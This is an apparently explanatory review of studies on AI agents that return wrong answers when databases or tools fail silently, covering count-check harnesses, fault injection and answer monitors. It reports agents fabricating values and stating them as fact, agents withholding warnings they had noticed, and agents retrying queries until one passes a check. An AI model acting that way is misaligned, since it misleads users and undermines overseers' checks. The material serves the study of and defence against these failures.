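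By combining all the signs, SQLens flagged 45% of CHESS's wrong queries, and 53% of the queries it flagged were wrong. Asking the model alone flagged 16% of the wrong queries, with similar precision. Unflagged queries still deserve some caution. About 68% of all CHESS's queries were right, and these figures imply that about 76% of the unflagged ones were.

A warning sign also gives the model something specific to fix. When Gong and colleagues asked the model to debug queries from a basic prompt without giving it any warning signs, it corrected 22 wrong queries and broke 21 right ones. With SQLens, it corrected 66 and broke 16.

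### Checks that users and developers can add

Counting rows before and after a join is a quick way to find double counting. The orders table has two rows and the joined table has four, so any sum of order amounts should be checked. Row counts can also reveal lost rows, because an ordinary join drops an order that has no items. But the two effects can cancel out. If order A had no items and order B had two, the join would drop A and duplicate B, still leaving two rows. Counting distinct order numbers would reveal this, because only one would remain. Neither count detects a wrong filter or a wrong column.

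Another check is to compare the result with an independent total. If the shop's accounts show sales of 300 for the same period, 700 cannot be right. This catches duplicated rows, lost rows and any wrong filter that changes the total. It misses mistakes that leave the total unchanged, such as crediting a sale to the wrong region, and mistakes that both figures share, such as including cancelled orders. A second query from the same agent is a poor substitute for the accounts because it may repeat the same join.

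Developers can also test an agent with questions whose answers they know. A small test database works well if it contains deliberate traps, such as two customers with the same name, an order without items, a tie for first place and numbers stored as text. An ordinary copy of the data may contain none of these. For this reason, most of the wrong groupings in the audit by Liu and colleagues still produced the right result on the original database. Tests with known answers reveal mistakes that an agent makes repeatedly, but not whether its answer to a new question is correct.

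Benchmark answers need checking too. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of their 508 benchmark questions have a faulty reference query. One is meant to find the most fuel-efficient car model but sorts the mileage figures as text instead of numbers, so it returns a Citroën instead of a Mazda. Another searches for a student called "timmothy ward" in lower case and finds nobody, because the database stores the name with capitals.

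For users who cannot read SQL, the most useful addition may be a list of the query's filters in plain words. A user who asked about Acme Holdings in the South would quickly notice "Company: Acme Trading. Region: all." Wrong filters were the largest category in the audit, and the list would expose substitute companies, dropped conditions and an "or" in place of an "and". Ordinary code should produce the list from the query, because a model's description might not match the query it wrote. The list should also show how many rows match each filter, so that a wrongly guessed value such as "SW" appears with a 0 beside it, and it should convert date codes such as 60173 into readable dates.

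A list of filters doesn't reveal double counting. For the query that returned 700, the list would read "All orders, no filters", which is what the user asked for.

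## Public data services that ignore part of a request

An agent can also get a wrong count because the service ignores part of its request, as the catalogue did when it returned 260 liver samples across all species. Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research services for this in a November 2026 study. They requested a count from each service with no filter, with the documented filter, and with each of two or three plausible but wrong filter names. Ten services ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success code and no warning.

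Dip and colleagues also tried mistyping a filter's value, such as a year, and three services dropped the filter. When they asked for more records per page than the service allows, 6 of the 14 services they could test sent a shorter page without an error. Altogether, 11 of the 15 services had at least one of these silent faults. The table shows eight of the 15.

| Service | Count with a misnamed filter | Correct count | Mistyped value | Oversized page |
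|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | Error | Cut short |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | Error | Error |
| NCBI Gene | 37,885 | 1,567 | Applied as typed | Sent in full |
| Europe PMC (biomedical papers) | 291,095 | 15,436 | Filter ignored | Error |
| GitHub search (software) | 55,661 | 17,225 | Filter ignored | Cut short |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 18,185 | 11,212 | Filter ignored | Cut short |
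| ClinicalTrials.gov | Error | 1,963 | Error | Cut short |
| Crossref (research papers) | Error | 4,268 | Error | Error |

ChEMBL's count was 691 times too large, which an expert might notice. iNaturalist's was only 1.6 times too large, so it would look normal to almost anyone. Since the researchers chose the wrong names themselves, the survey shows how services respond to such mistakes, but not how often agents make them.

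Commercial services can also ignore part of a request. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched one for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. When they entered the range as "51,200", the format the service expected, it returned 28,417 people. When they entered "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as a search with no size filter.

Li and colleagues then sent altered requests to services from 27 vendors. When only a written description stated which values a filter accepts, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. When the service's published definition stated the rule in a form that software can check, all 111 requests produced an error. Nearly all of these errors came from Monid, an intermediary that checked each request before passing it on, so they show that such checks work, but not that the vendors' own services would reject the requests. Li and colleagues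 are affiliated with the organisation that runs Monid.

The two studies treat empty results differently. If a service searches for a value that matches none of its records and returns 0, Dip and colleagues count that as correct because the service applied the filter. Li and colleagues count it as a silent failure if the service holds the records under another term. In 41% of the 94 agent runs that ended with such a 0, the agent told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% it made up a figure.

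### The count check

A single reply such as "120" gives no sign that the service ignored a filter, but several replies can contradict each other. An *invariant* is a relation that must hold among correct results, so a violation proves that at least one result is wrong. Dip and colleagues built a harness called SilentGuard that checks a set of invariants.

Its main check is for counts. Every record that meets condition A either meets condition B or does not, so the two groups must add up to all the records that meet A:

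N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue holds 400 samples, of which 120 are tumours (condition A), and 45 of those tumours have the quality-control result "pass" (condition B). An agent asks for tumours with the result "pass". The harness then sends two more queries, one for tumours without that result and one for all tumours. The counts with and without the result should add up to the count for all tumours (45 + 75 = 120). If the service ignores B, it returns 120 for all three queries, so the two counts add up to 240 instead of 120 and the check fails.

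The table shows what the check does with other faults, assuming that 200 of the 400 samples have the result "pass" and another 25 tumours have "pass with warnings".

| What the service does | A and B | A and not B | Sum | A alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 45 | 75 | 120 | 120 | Passes |
| Ignores B | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | Fails |
| Joins conditions with "or" | 275 | 245 | 520 | 120 | Fails |
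| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Fails |
| Adds 1 to every count | 46 | 76 | 122 | 121 | Fails |
| Ignores "not" | 45 | 45 | 90 | 120 | Fails, though 45 is right |
| Accepts any result that starts with "pass" | 70 | 50 | 120 | 120 | Passes, though 70 is wrong |

The last row shows the main kind of error the check misses. The service consistently replaces B with a broader condition, and the records that meet that condition and those that don't still add up to 120. The check proves that the service split the tumours into two groups, but not that it split them as the user meant.

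The harness also has to repeat the check for each condition. Suppose the service applies B but ignores A. It then returns 200 records for "A and B", 200 for "A and not B" and 400 for "A", which add up correctly. Splitting on A instead reveals the fault, because the service returns 200 records each for "B and A", "B and not A" and "B", so the two parts add up to 400 rather than 200.

Missing values can cause a false alarm. Suppose 20 of the 75 other tumours have no quality-control result. Many databases leave such records out of both groups, so the sum is 45 + 55 = 100 and the check fails, even though 45 is right. Rigger and Su (2020) used a similar idea to test database software in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*. They avoided this problem by splitting records into three groups, according to whether a condition is true, false or unknown. Their method found 175 bugs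 in widely used systems, including 77 logic bugs, which produce wrong results. SilentGuard uses only two groups. Its check held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is a small sample. The check could also fail if the database changes between queries.

### Other exact checks and learned checks

SilentGuard has several other checks that Dip and colleagues call exact, meaning that a correct service should always pass them:

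- The parameter check compares the names in a request with the service's published list of parameters and blocks any unknown name before the request runs. It cannot detect a mistyped value.
- The value-swap check repeats a query with a different value for the filter. If the count stays the same, the service probably ignored the filter. This check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the survey. It isn't quite exact, since two values can have equal counts by chance.
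- For lists, the record check tests whether every record meets the filter, whether any record appears twice, and whether the length of the list matches the stated total. It can find records that should not be there, but not ones that the service never sent.

The parameter check would miss the mistyped values on Europe PMC, GitHub and iNaturalist, so Dip and colleagues used the count check or the value-swap check, depending on the service. These checks flagged all 15 mistyped queries and none of the 15 correctly spelled ones.

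For the many tools that have no exact relation to test, SilentGuard uses a method from *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) that learns rules from runs without faults. For example, if there are at least three results with a price and every price is a positive number, the program adopts the rule that prices are positive. It also learns which fields always appear, which values repeat part of the request, which categories occur, which numbers have a fixed linear relation, and which dates come first. On difficult tasks from the ToolMaze benchmark, these rules flagged about 80% of silently faulty results and 1.4% of good ones.

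Learned rules are much less useful for detecting wrong counts, because 120 and 45 are both positive, well-formed numbers. In tests by Dip and colleagues, the rules flagged results in only 3.5% of runs with a fault, compared with 6.2% of runs without one.

### Releasing, withholding or warning

The harness decides what to do with a result as follows:

1. It runs every check that applies and releases the result if all of them pass.
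2. If a check fails, it sends the same request once more and releases the new result if that one passes.
3. If an exact check fails again, it removes the value and tells the agent to try a different query or answer that the count cannot be determined.
4. If only a learned check fails again, it leaves the value visible and adds a warning.

The last two steps differ because of the risk of a false alarm. For a rule that held in all *n* clean examples, the harness estimates this risk as 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), and it withholds a value only if the estimate is 1% or less. A learned rule would need at least 98 examples to meet that limit. The best-supported rule in the tests had 52, so learned rules produced only warnings. The harness treats the risk for exact checks as zero.

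For counts, the harness also controls the final answer. If the agent reports a number that did not pass the check, the harness rejects it up to twice and then answers that the count cannot be determined. The number must also come from a query with at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. Otherwise the agent could drop the condition that failed, get a verified count of all tumours, and report that instead.

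### Warnings compared with enforcement

To compare ways of using the checks, Dip and colleagues built a test catalogue of 400 synthetic records. Each of 36 tasks asked how many records met two or three conditions, and the catalogue returned only a count, so agents could not inspect the records. They broke the catalogue in six ways. Five were the faults in the table above that make the check fail, and the sixth made the catalogue ignore any filter on one particular field, wherever it stood in the query. Each fault lasted for a whole run. Seven open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, attempted every task twice under each fault and twice with no fault.

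Some of the methods used a judge, a second language model that labels each result trustworthy or suspect. The table gives average percentages for the seven models, with fault-free runs in the last column and runs with a fault in the others.

| Method | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Permission to abstain, without a check | 73.3 | 16.4 | 10.3 | 86.1 |
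| Warning from the count check | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| Judge without the extra queries, harness blocks | 70.8 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 83.7 |
| Judge with the extra queries, advice only | 71.2 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 86.5 |
| Judge with the extra queries, harness blocks | 6.1 | 3.5 | 90.4 | 81.7 |
| SilentGuard | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

A judge that saw only the request and the reply barely helped, even when the harness blocked every result the judge called suspect. Like the agent, it could not tell from the number 120 whether the service had applied the second condition. Once the judge also saw the results of the extra queries to the service, it flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault and 13.9% of runs without one.

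Evidence alone did not reliably stop agents from reporting wrong counts either. When the judge's verdict was only advice, agents reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. After a direct warning from an earlier version of the count check, they did so in 64.4% of the warned runs. The warning still had an effect. Agents' average stated confidence fell from 1.00 in runs without a fault to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The answers that mentioned it were graded as wrong, but a user who read them closely would have had a reason to doubt them.

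Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. They altered the results that 14 models received from tools such as web search and a code runner. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong calculation, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of cases. But across all the models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated altered search results or calculations included a warning to the user.

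*Abstention* means declining to answer, for example by saying that the answer cannot be determined. Wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2% when the prompt allowed agents to abstain, which suggests that many agents had assumed they must supply a number. However, the same prompt also told agents that a service may ignore part of a request and that they should not blindly trust it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of permission from that of the added caution. Results also varied by model, with wrong answers ranging from 0% to 59%. Without the count check, the same prompt had almost no effect.

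Enforcement made the outcome depend much less on the model, and no open model gave wrong answers in more than 4% of runs with SilentGuard. Hiding the failed count also seems to matter. In a variant that accepted only verified counts but left the failed count visible, wrong answers averaged 8.8% of runs and reached 24.8% for one model. Agents in this variant often tried other queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

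Warnings may work better when they offer the agent another way to get the answer. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's main test on ToolMaze, warnings that listed alternative tools raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1%, but the gain disappeared without the list. Similarly, Dip and colleagues found that a warning naming other tools left 37.2% of answers wrong instead of 70.1%, though this was still far more than enforcement left.

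### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI has since released newer models, including those in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of answers that were wrong when there was a fault, and the second is the percentage that were correct when there was none.

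| Method | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89.4 / 98.6 | 62.3 / 93.1 | 59.0 / 84.7 |
| Model runs the count check itself | 2.5 / 29.2 | 3.9 / 15.3 | 6.9 / 16.7 |
| Warning | 11.3 / 77.8 | 53.9 / 68.1 | 63.2 / 69.4 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 2.3 / 86.1 | 35.9 / 76.4 | 45.1 / 73.6 |
| SilentGuard | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 98.6 | 1.4 / 95.8 |

Of the three models, Sol was the most accurate when the catalogue worked but the most often wrong when it did not. A more capable model is no better able to detect a fault that leaves no sign in the reply, and it may be more likely to finish the task and report the number. However, Sol responded to warnings much better than the other two.

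Asking the models to run the check themselves nearly eliminated wrong answers, but the models then answered few tasks correctly even when nothing was broken. Dip and colleagues suspect that the models mostly refused to give a count. Other researchers cannot examine why, because these runs took place on the internal platform of the biotechnology company Genentech, whose policy bars releasing the logs.

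### Results on real services

Dip and colleagues also tested agents on nine of the public services, with five counting tasks for each. They gave the agents documentation with the wrong name for one filter, and the service was known to ignore that name. The seven open models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs with no guard and 21.3% with SilentGuard. For the GPT-5.6 models, SilentGuard reduced the rate from 57.8% to 8.9%. These rates apply to agents given faulty documentation, not to ordinary use. With the right documentation, unguarded open models answered 92.1% of the tasks correctly.

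Agents often recovered here, unlike in the test catalogue. The parameter check blocked the wrong name and listed the allowed ones, so the agent could correct its request and get the right count from the service. The open models' correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. The parameter check alone did as well as the whole of SilentGuard, leaving 21.0% of answers wrong.

Most of the remaining errors were on services that take their filters inside a search phrase. NCBI Gene, for example, expects "human[orgn]" within the search text, so a list of parameter names does not tell the agent how to write the filter. With SilentGuard, the open models still gave wrong answers in 57% of runs on NCBI Gene, but in none on ChEMBL or iNaturalist. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers from such services and found that the count check would have caught only 8. In most of the others, the agent had written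 a different query from the one the task required, and the service's responses to that query were consistent.

The parameter check did not help when the documentation gave the right parameter name but the wrong date format. iNaturalist ignored dates in that format, and open models with only the parameter check were wrong every time. When SilentGuard also used the value-swap check, wrong answers fell to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct. In the rest, the agent said it could not determine the count.

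### What the checks cost and what they miss

The count check needs two extra queries for each condition, so a request with three conditions needs six. In runs with a fault, SilentGuard took 18.9 seconds on average, compared with 9.2 with no guard and 47.2 with the judge. It also used almost three times as much model text as runs with no guard, because agents took more turns. Stopping at the first failed check would detect the same faults and reduce the average number of extra queries on faulty results from 5.2 to 2.3.

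A larger drawback is that users often get no number. The unguarded agents were correct in 16.4% of runs with a fault, mainly because the fault that ignored "not" rarely affected the requested count. SilentGuard also withheld most of those correct counts, which reduced the share of correct runs to 2.4%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how often services fail. Dip and colleagues combined the results for runs with and without faults to estimate performance at different fault rates. If a quarter of runs had a fault, unguarded agents would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those wrong. Out of 100 tasks, that is about 68 right and 22 wrong answers without the guard, and 65 right and 2 wrong with it. Losing three right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones seems worthwhile.

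Whether SilentGuard scores higher also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention scores 0. In runs with one of the six original faults, SilentGuard reduces correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4% and wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7%. It therefore scores higher whenever λ is above about 0.2 (14.0 ÷ 72.3), meaning that a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good.

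The results were weaker for faults that SilentGuard was not designed to catch. After finalizing the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new fault types and ran 36 tasks with each, using the harness without a language model. SilentGuard reduced the share of wrong counts from 61.1% to 24.5%, but it also reduced the share of correct counts from 38.9% to 19.0%. By the same calculation, the break-even value of λ rises to about 0.5.

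All 53 remaining wrong counts came from cases where the check detected nothing. For example, the check never flagged a fault that matched words by their stem, which could make a search also count records with related words. It also missed a faulty join, which counted some records more than once, in 21 of 36 tasks, since inflated counts can still add up. In a separate test, the researchers built a service designed to hide its fault when answering the extra queries, and the full check caught only 2.8% of its wrong counts. Finding such errors requires an independent source, such as a second database.

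Dip and colleagues also tried having the harness repair a failed count by calculating it another way. On the six original faults, this gave the correct count in 57.3% of runs and a wrong one in 3.0%. But on the new faults, it produced 49 wrong counts marked as verified. A user would have more reason to trust these counts than an unchecked answer, so automatic repair is risky unless the developer knows which faults to expect.

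Sending each request twice does not help when a fault persists, and it left 74.4% of answers wrong in the test catalogue. On ToolMaze tasks where the fault affected only the first call, it completed 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But it also repeated bookings, payments and messages, so it suits only requests that change nothing.

### Preventing the fault

Services can prevent many of these failures by rejecting unknown filter names and stating which values each filter accepts. Li and colleagues tested the second measure on a people-search filter for departments. The filter's description gave only one example, "executive", although the service accepted at least 17 other terms. When the task concerned a department that the service listed under a different term, 12 models chose an invalid value in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the accepted terms to the filter's machine-readable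 definition, none of 89 attempts failed.

A list of accepted values has to be complete, though. A car-listing service described its condition filter as "used or new", but it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When a task required certified cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts and received a normal-looking list of the wrong cars. The count check would not catch this, because the service applied the filter as the agent had written it.

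Developers who can't change a service can still add the parameter check to their own harness. It needs only the published list of parameter names and, unlike the count check, no extra queries. If the service has a search page, users can run the count check by hand to see whether the number of records that meet a condition and the number that don't add up to the total. This is more reliable than asking an agent for all three numbers, because the agent could adjust or invent one to make the sum work.

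## Tools that return partial or altered data

A service that ignores a filter returns a correct count for the wrong request. A tool can also receive the right request but return only some of the rows or a wrong value. Researchers study such cases by *fault injection*, deliberately breaking a tool in a test to see how the agent reacts. An experiment published in October 2026 recorded whether agents remarked on bad results, and one published in November compared agents' final answers with the correct answers.

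### How often agents notice a wrong value

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. The models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it acts, and an ordinary model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model attempted every task twice with working tools and twice with each of four faults. The Claude pair then repeated the whole set with an extra instruction, which brought the total to 1,920 trials.

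Three of the faults produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a rejected input name. The fourth returned a result in the right format with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally. In 226 trials the agent never made a call that would trigger the fault, so Kraishan analysed the other 1,694.

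Kraishan then used a language model to classify whether the agent had treated a tool result as a problem. For each trial, the model received one tool result and the agent's next message, but no information about whether there had been a fault. Kraishan also labelled a sample of 92 trials by hand, and these labels matched the model's in 86% of them.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
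|---|---|---|
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |

Agents also complained about 26.8% of correct results, so some of their complaints about wrong values would have occurred anyway. If these false alarms are equally common when the value is wrong, and unrelated to whether the agent spots the fault, agents noticed about 44% of the wrong values ((58.8 − 26.8) ÷ 73.2). The same calculation gives 88% for explicit errors.

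False alarms also make an agent's complaint weak evidence that a result is wrong. If 10% of results that arrive without an error message are wrong, then by Bayes' rule a complaint raises the chance that a result is wrong to only about 20%, and the absence of a complaint lowers it only to about 6%.

The rates for the three explicit errors were within a point of each other, although a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. Agents therefore seem to react mainly to the error message and much less to the content of a result. The source of a result also affects whether models accept it. Yang and colleagues altered the results of searches and calculations, and found that six models adopted 40.2% of wrong calculations from a code tool. The models adopted only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs, though they also had no tool to call in that condition.

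An agent may miss a wrong value because it has seen no evidence against it. A fuel reading above the tank's capacity is clearly wrong, but a share price that is 20% too high may be consistent with everything the agent has seen. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 runs in which agents relied on a false tool result and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the false result in only 17 of those runs.

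Tests that only check whether the agent completed its task can miss this kind of error. Kraishan compared the final state of the bookings, files and other records with their final state in a separate, fault-free run of the same model. The two matched in 60.4% of trials with a silent wrong value and in 63.3% of trials without any fault, so by this measure the fault did almost no harm. However, a wrong value that the agent only reads changes what it tells the user but not the records. In one of Panthi and Abdelfattah's tests, agents carried corrupted values forward in about a fifth of the runs where this could be traced, and about two thirds of those runs still counted as successes.

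### What agents report when a tool fails

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded agents' answers. They built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and wrote 30 tasks, each with an alternative route to the answer. Four agents attempted the tasks in 2,100 runs under nine types of fault, plus further runs without faults.

Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the ground truth and classified it as correct, an honest failure (the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result), or fabricated (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact). The fabricated class is broad and includes correct arithmetic on incomplete data. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a dataset, and the agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was 48,750.

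The table gives the percentages for each model in the runs with faults.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 5.5 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9 | 25.9 | 55.2 |
| All four | 45.6 | 17.3 | 37.1 |

Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek, but it fabricated more than three times as often. More than half of Haiku's failures were wrong answers presented as fact. A user who knew only the success rates would consider the two models about equally reliable.

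The type of fault mattered even more than the model. The next table combines the results for the four models and shows what happened if the agent retried the same call.

| Fault | On retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Degraded again | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
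| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Command failed | Fails again | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

Permission errors led to the fewest correct answers, but agents usually admitted the failure. Partial data led to the most fabrication for every model, and even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of those runs.

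These figures probably understate the danger of partial data. In 84 of the 307 runs with that fault, the data stayed the same, for instance because the tool had only one row to return. If all the fabricated answers came from the 223 runs where the data did change, the fabrication rate in those runs would be about 56%. This is an upper limit, since agents may also have fabricated some answers when the data was intact.

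### Accepting bad data on first contact

Kaynar and colleagues use the term *silent ingestion* for cases where an agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on that data. They argue that this explains these wrong answers more often than the agent retrying a broken tool several times, running out of options and inventing something.

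Kaynar and colleagues first counted how often agents retried a call that visibly kept failing. Agents that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried three or more times. This doesn't fit the first explanation, but it doesn't prove the second. Permission errors prompt both retries and honest reports, so the difference may partly reflect which faults the agents encountered. When the researchers looked only at permission and login errors, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often agents retried.

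Partial data never trigger a visible failure, so for partial and malformed data the researchers instead counted how many times the agent repeated the affected call. The agent repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs (91%), and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. It repeated the call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to show whether more repeats help.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed only what the tool returned, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it reported that the data were unavailable. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% when the tool reported the data unavailable. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell only from 37% to 33%, so it often fabricated even without misleading data.

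"Silent" describes an agent's behavior, so some silent agents may still have noticed the problem. As described in the previous section, two Qwen models often mentioned a conflict in their reasoning but still reported the wrong calculation.

### A monitor that checks the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a second model as a monitor: Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents. Once an error appears in the trace, the monitor reviews each step. It can send the agent advice up to five times per run, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work.

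Before the agent submits its final answer, the monitor also checks the answer. An early version simply asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones, so an objection said little about whether the answer was wrong. The researchers replaced that question with four checks, and ordinary code performs all but the last:

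1. **Is the value in any tool output?** The code extracts the main values from the answer and searches for them in everything the tools returned. The monitor objects if it finds none of them.
2. **Does the answer state a value?** If it contains nothing that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and then checks again.
3. **Does recomputation agree?** For a sum, average or count, the code repeats the calculation on the rows that the agent retrieved and objects if the results differ.
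4. **Does the answer address the question?** A language model looks for answers to a materially different question, such as the largest customer when the user asked for the largest order.

The recomputation runs before the monitor acts on the first check. Otherwise the monitor would flag many correct totals, because an agent that adds up rows itself produces a number that no tool returned. The first check would also pass an answer with one real value and one invented value.

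The agent learns from an objection what to fix and may revise its answer once. The objection doesn't block the answer, so a mistaken one does less harm than it would in a harness that withholds results, such as the count-checking harness in the previous section.

The table gives the percentages for all four agents combined. The middle column shows a version without the fourth check.

| Outcome | No monitor | Code checks only | All four checks |
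|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Fabricated | 17.3 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Honest failure | 37.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 |

In 100 runs with faults, the full monitor produced about eleven more correct answers and six or seven fewer fabricated ones. The two Llama models gained most, with correct answers rising from 19% to 39% for the smaller and from 33% to 55% for the larger. Claude Haiku's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. Some correct answers were lost because the recomputation mishandled tasks that needed a further step, such as converting a total.

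Supervision during the run added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with 11 steps by the agent itself. The final checks added at most one call. They were not tested without this supervision, so some of the gain may come from a stronger model advising weaker ones.

The monitor helped least with partial data, the only fault for which Kaynar and colleagues report its results separately. The full monitor reduced fabrication from 38.3% to 32.1%, but with the code checks alone the rate was 40.7%. The totals imply that the full monitor cut fabrication roughly in half for the other eight faults combined, from about 13% to 7%. One reason is that the supervision starts only after an error, and partial data cause no error. The monitor did not intervene in 224 of the 324 runs planned with this fault.

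### Why recomputing cannot reveal missing rows

Recomputation can't detect missing data when the monitor uses the same incomplete tool output as the agent. Suppose the revenue dataset has four rows, with amounts of 12,000, 20,000, 9,750 and 7,000, which add up to 48,750. The tool returns only the first two. The agent and the monitor each add those two rows and get 32,000, so the monitor accepts the wrong answer.

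More careful arithmetic would not reveal this error, because the tool would return the same reply if the dataset had only those two rows and 32,000 were the true total. A check that uses only the reply cannot accept the correct total for the two-row dataset without also accepting the wrong total for the longer one. To tell the two cases apart, the monitor needs information from outside the reply, such as the number of rows in the original file.

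### Whether reasoning helps

The two experiments seem to give conflicting results about reasoning. When Kaynar and colleagues made their agents act without writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The share of correct answers barely changed, at 45.5%, so the agents were mainly giving false answers where they would otherwise have admitted failure.

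In Kraishan's experiment, however, the reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but were no more likely to reach the right final state. The first difference was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and only the Qwen result was clear under different methods of analysis.

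Results from two other studies help to explain the difference.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | Four agents with and without written reasoning | Fabricated 17.3% with, 25.6% without |
| Kraishan | Three reasoning models and three ordinary ones | Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3 235B with and without thinking | Repeated 57.7% of plausible wrong search results with, 75.7% without |
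| Panthi and Abdelfattah | Two DeepSeek V4 models with and without thinking | Completed 27 of 160 faulty tasks either way |

The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Kraishan's judge read what the agent wrote after the tool result, so a model that noticed a fault and said nothing counted as not noticing. A reasoning model may do much of its checking in private thinking that its messages leave out. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer, which can improve even if the agent never mentions the fault. The Qwen results fit this explanation, since thinking made Qwen models repeat fewer wrong values in Kaynar and colleagues' study and appear to notice fewer faults in Kraishan's.

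The ordinary models in Kraishan's experiment could still write out some reasoning between tool calls, so that experiment shows the effect of extra thinking, whereas the other removed reasoning altogether. Two of Kraishan's pairs compared separately trained models, so differences in training could have affected the results. DeepSeek-R1 also often wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness did not carry out. The thinking budget was only 2,048 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and a larger one might have given different results.

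Reasoning probably reduces wrong answers when the agent has something to check a result against. Without tools, Qwen3 235B solved 91% of the arithmetic problems when it could reason and 69% when it could not, so reasoning gave it a better chance of recognising a wrong calculation. But reasoning can't recover missing rows, and users shouldn't assume the data were good because a reasoning model reported no problem.

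### Instructions to check results

Under Kraishan's extra instruction, the Claude pair had to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. This had no clear effect on detection, which rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the reasoning model, both within the range of chance. Detection of silent wrong values fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Kaynar and colleagues instead told agents to report unavailable data and never make up values. The instruction reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, mostly when tools returned explicit errors. When tools returned partial data, the rate was 40% with the instruction and 38% without it. An agent that doesn't detect the missing data has no cue to follow the instruction.

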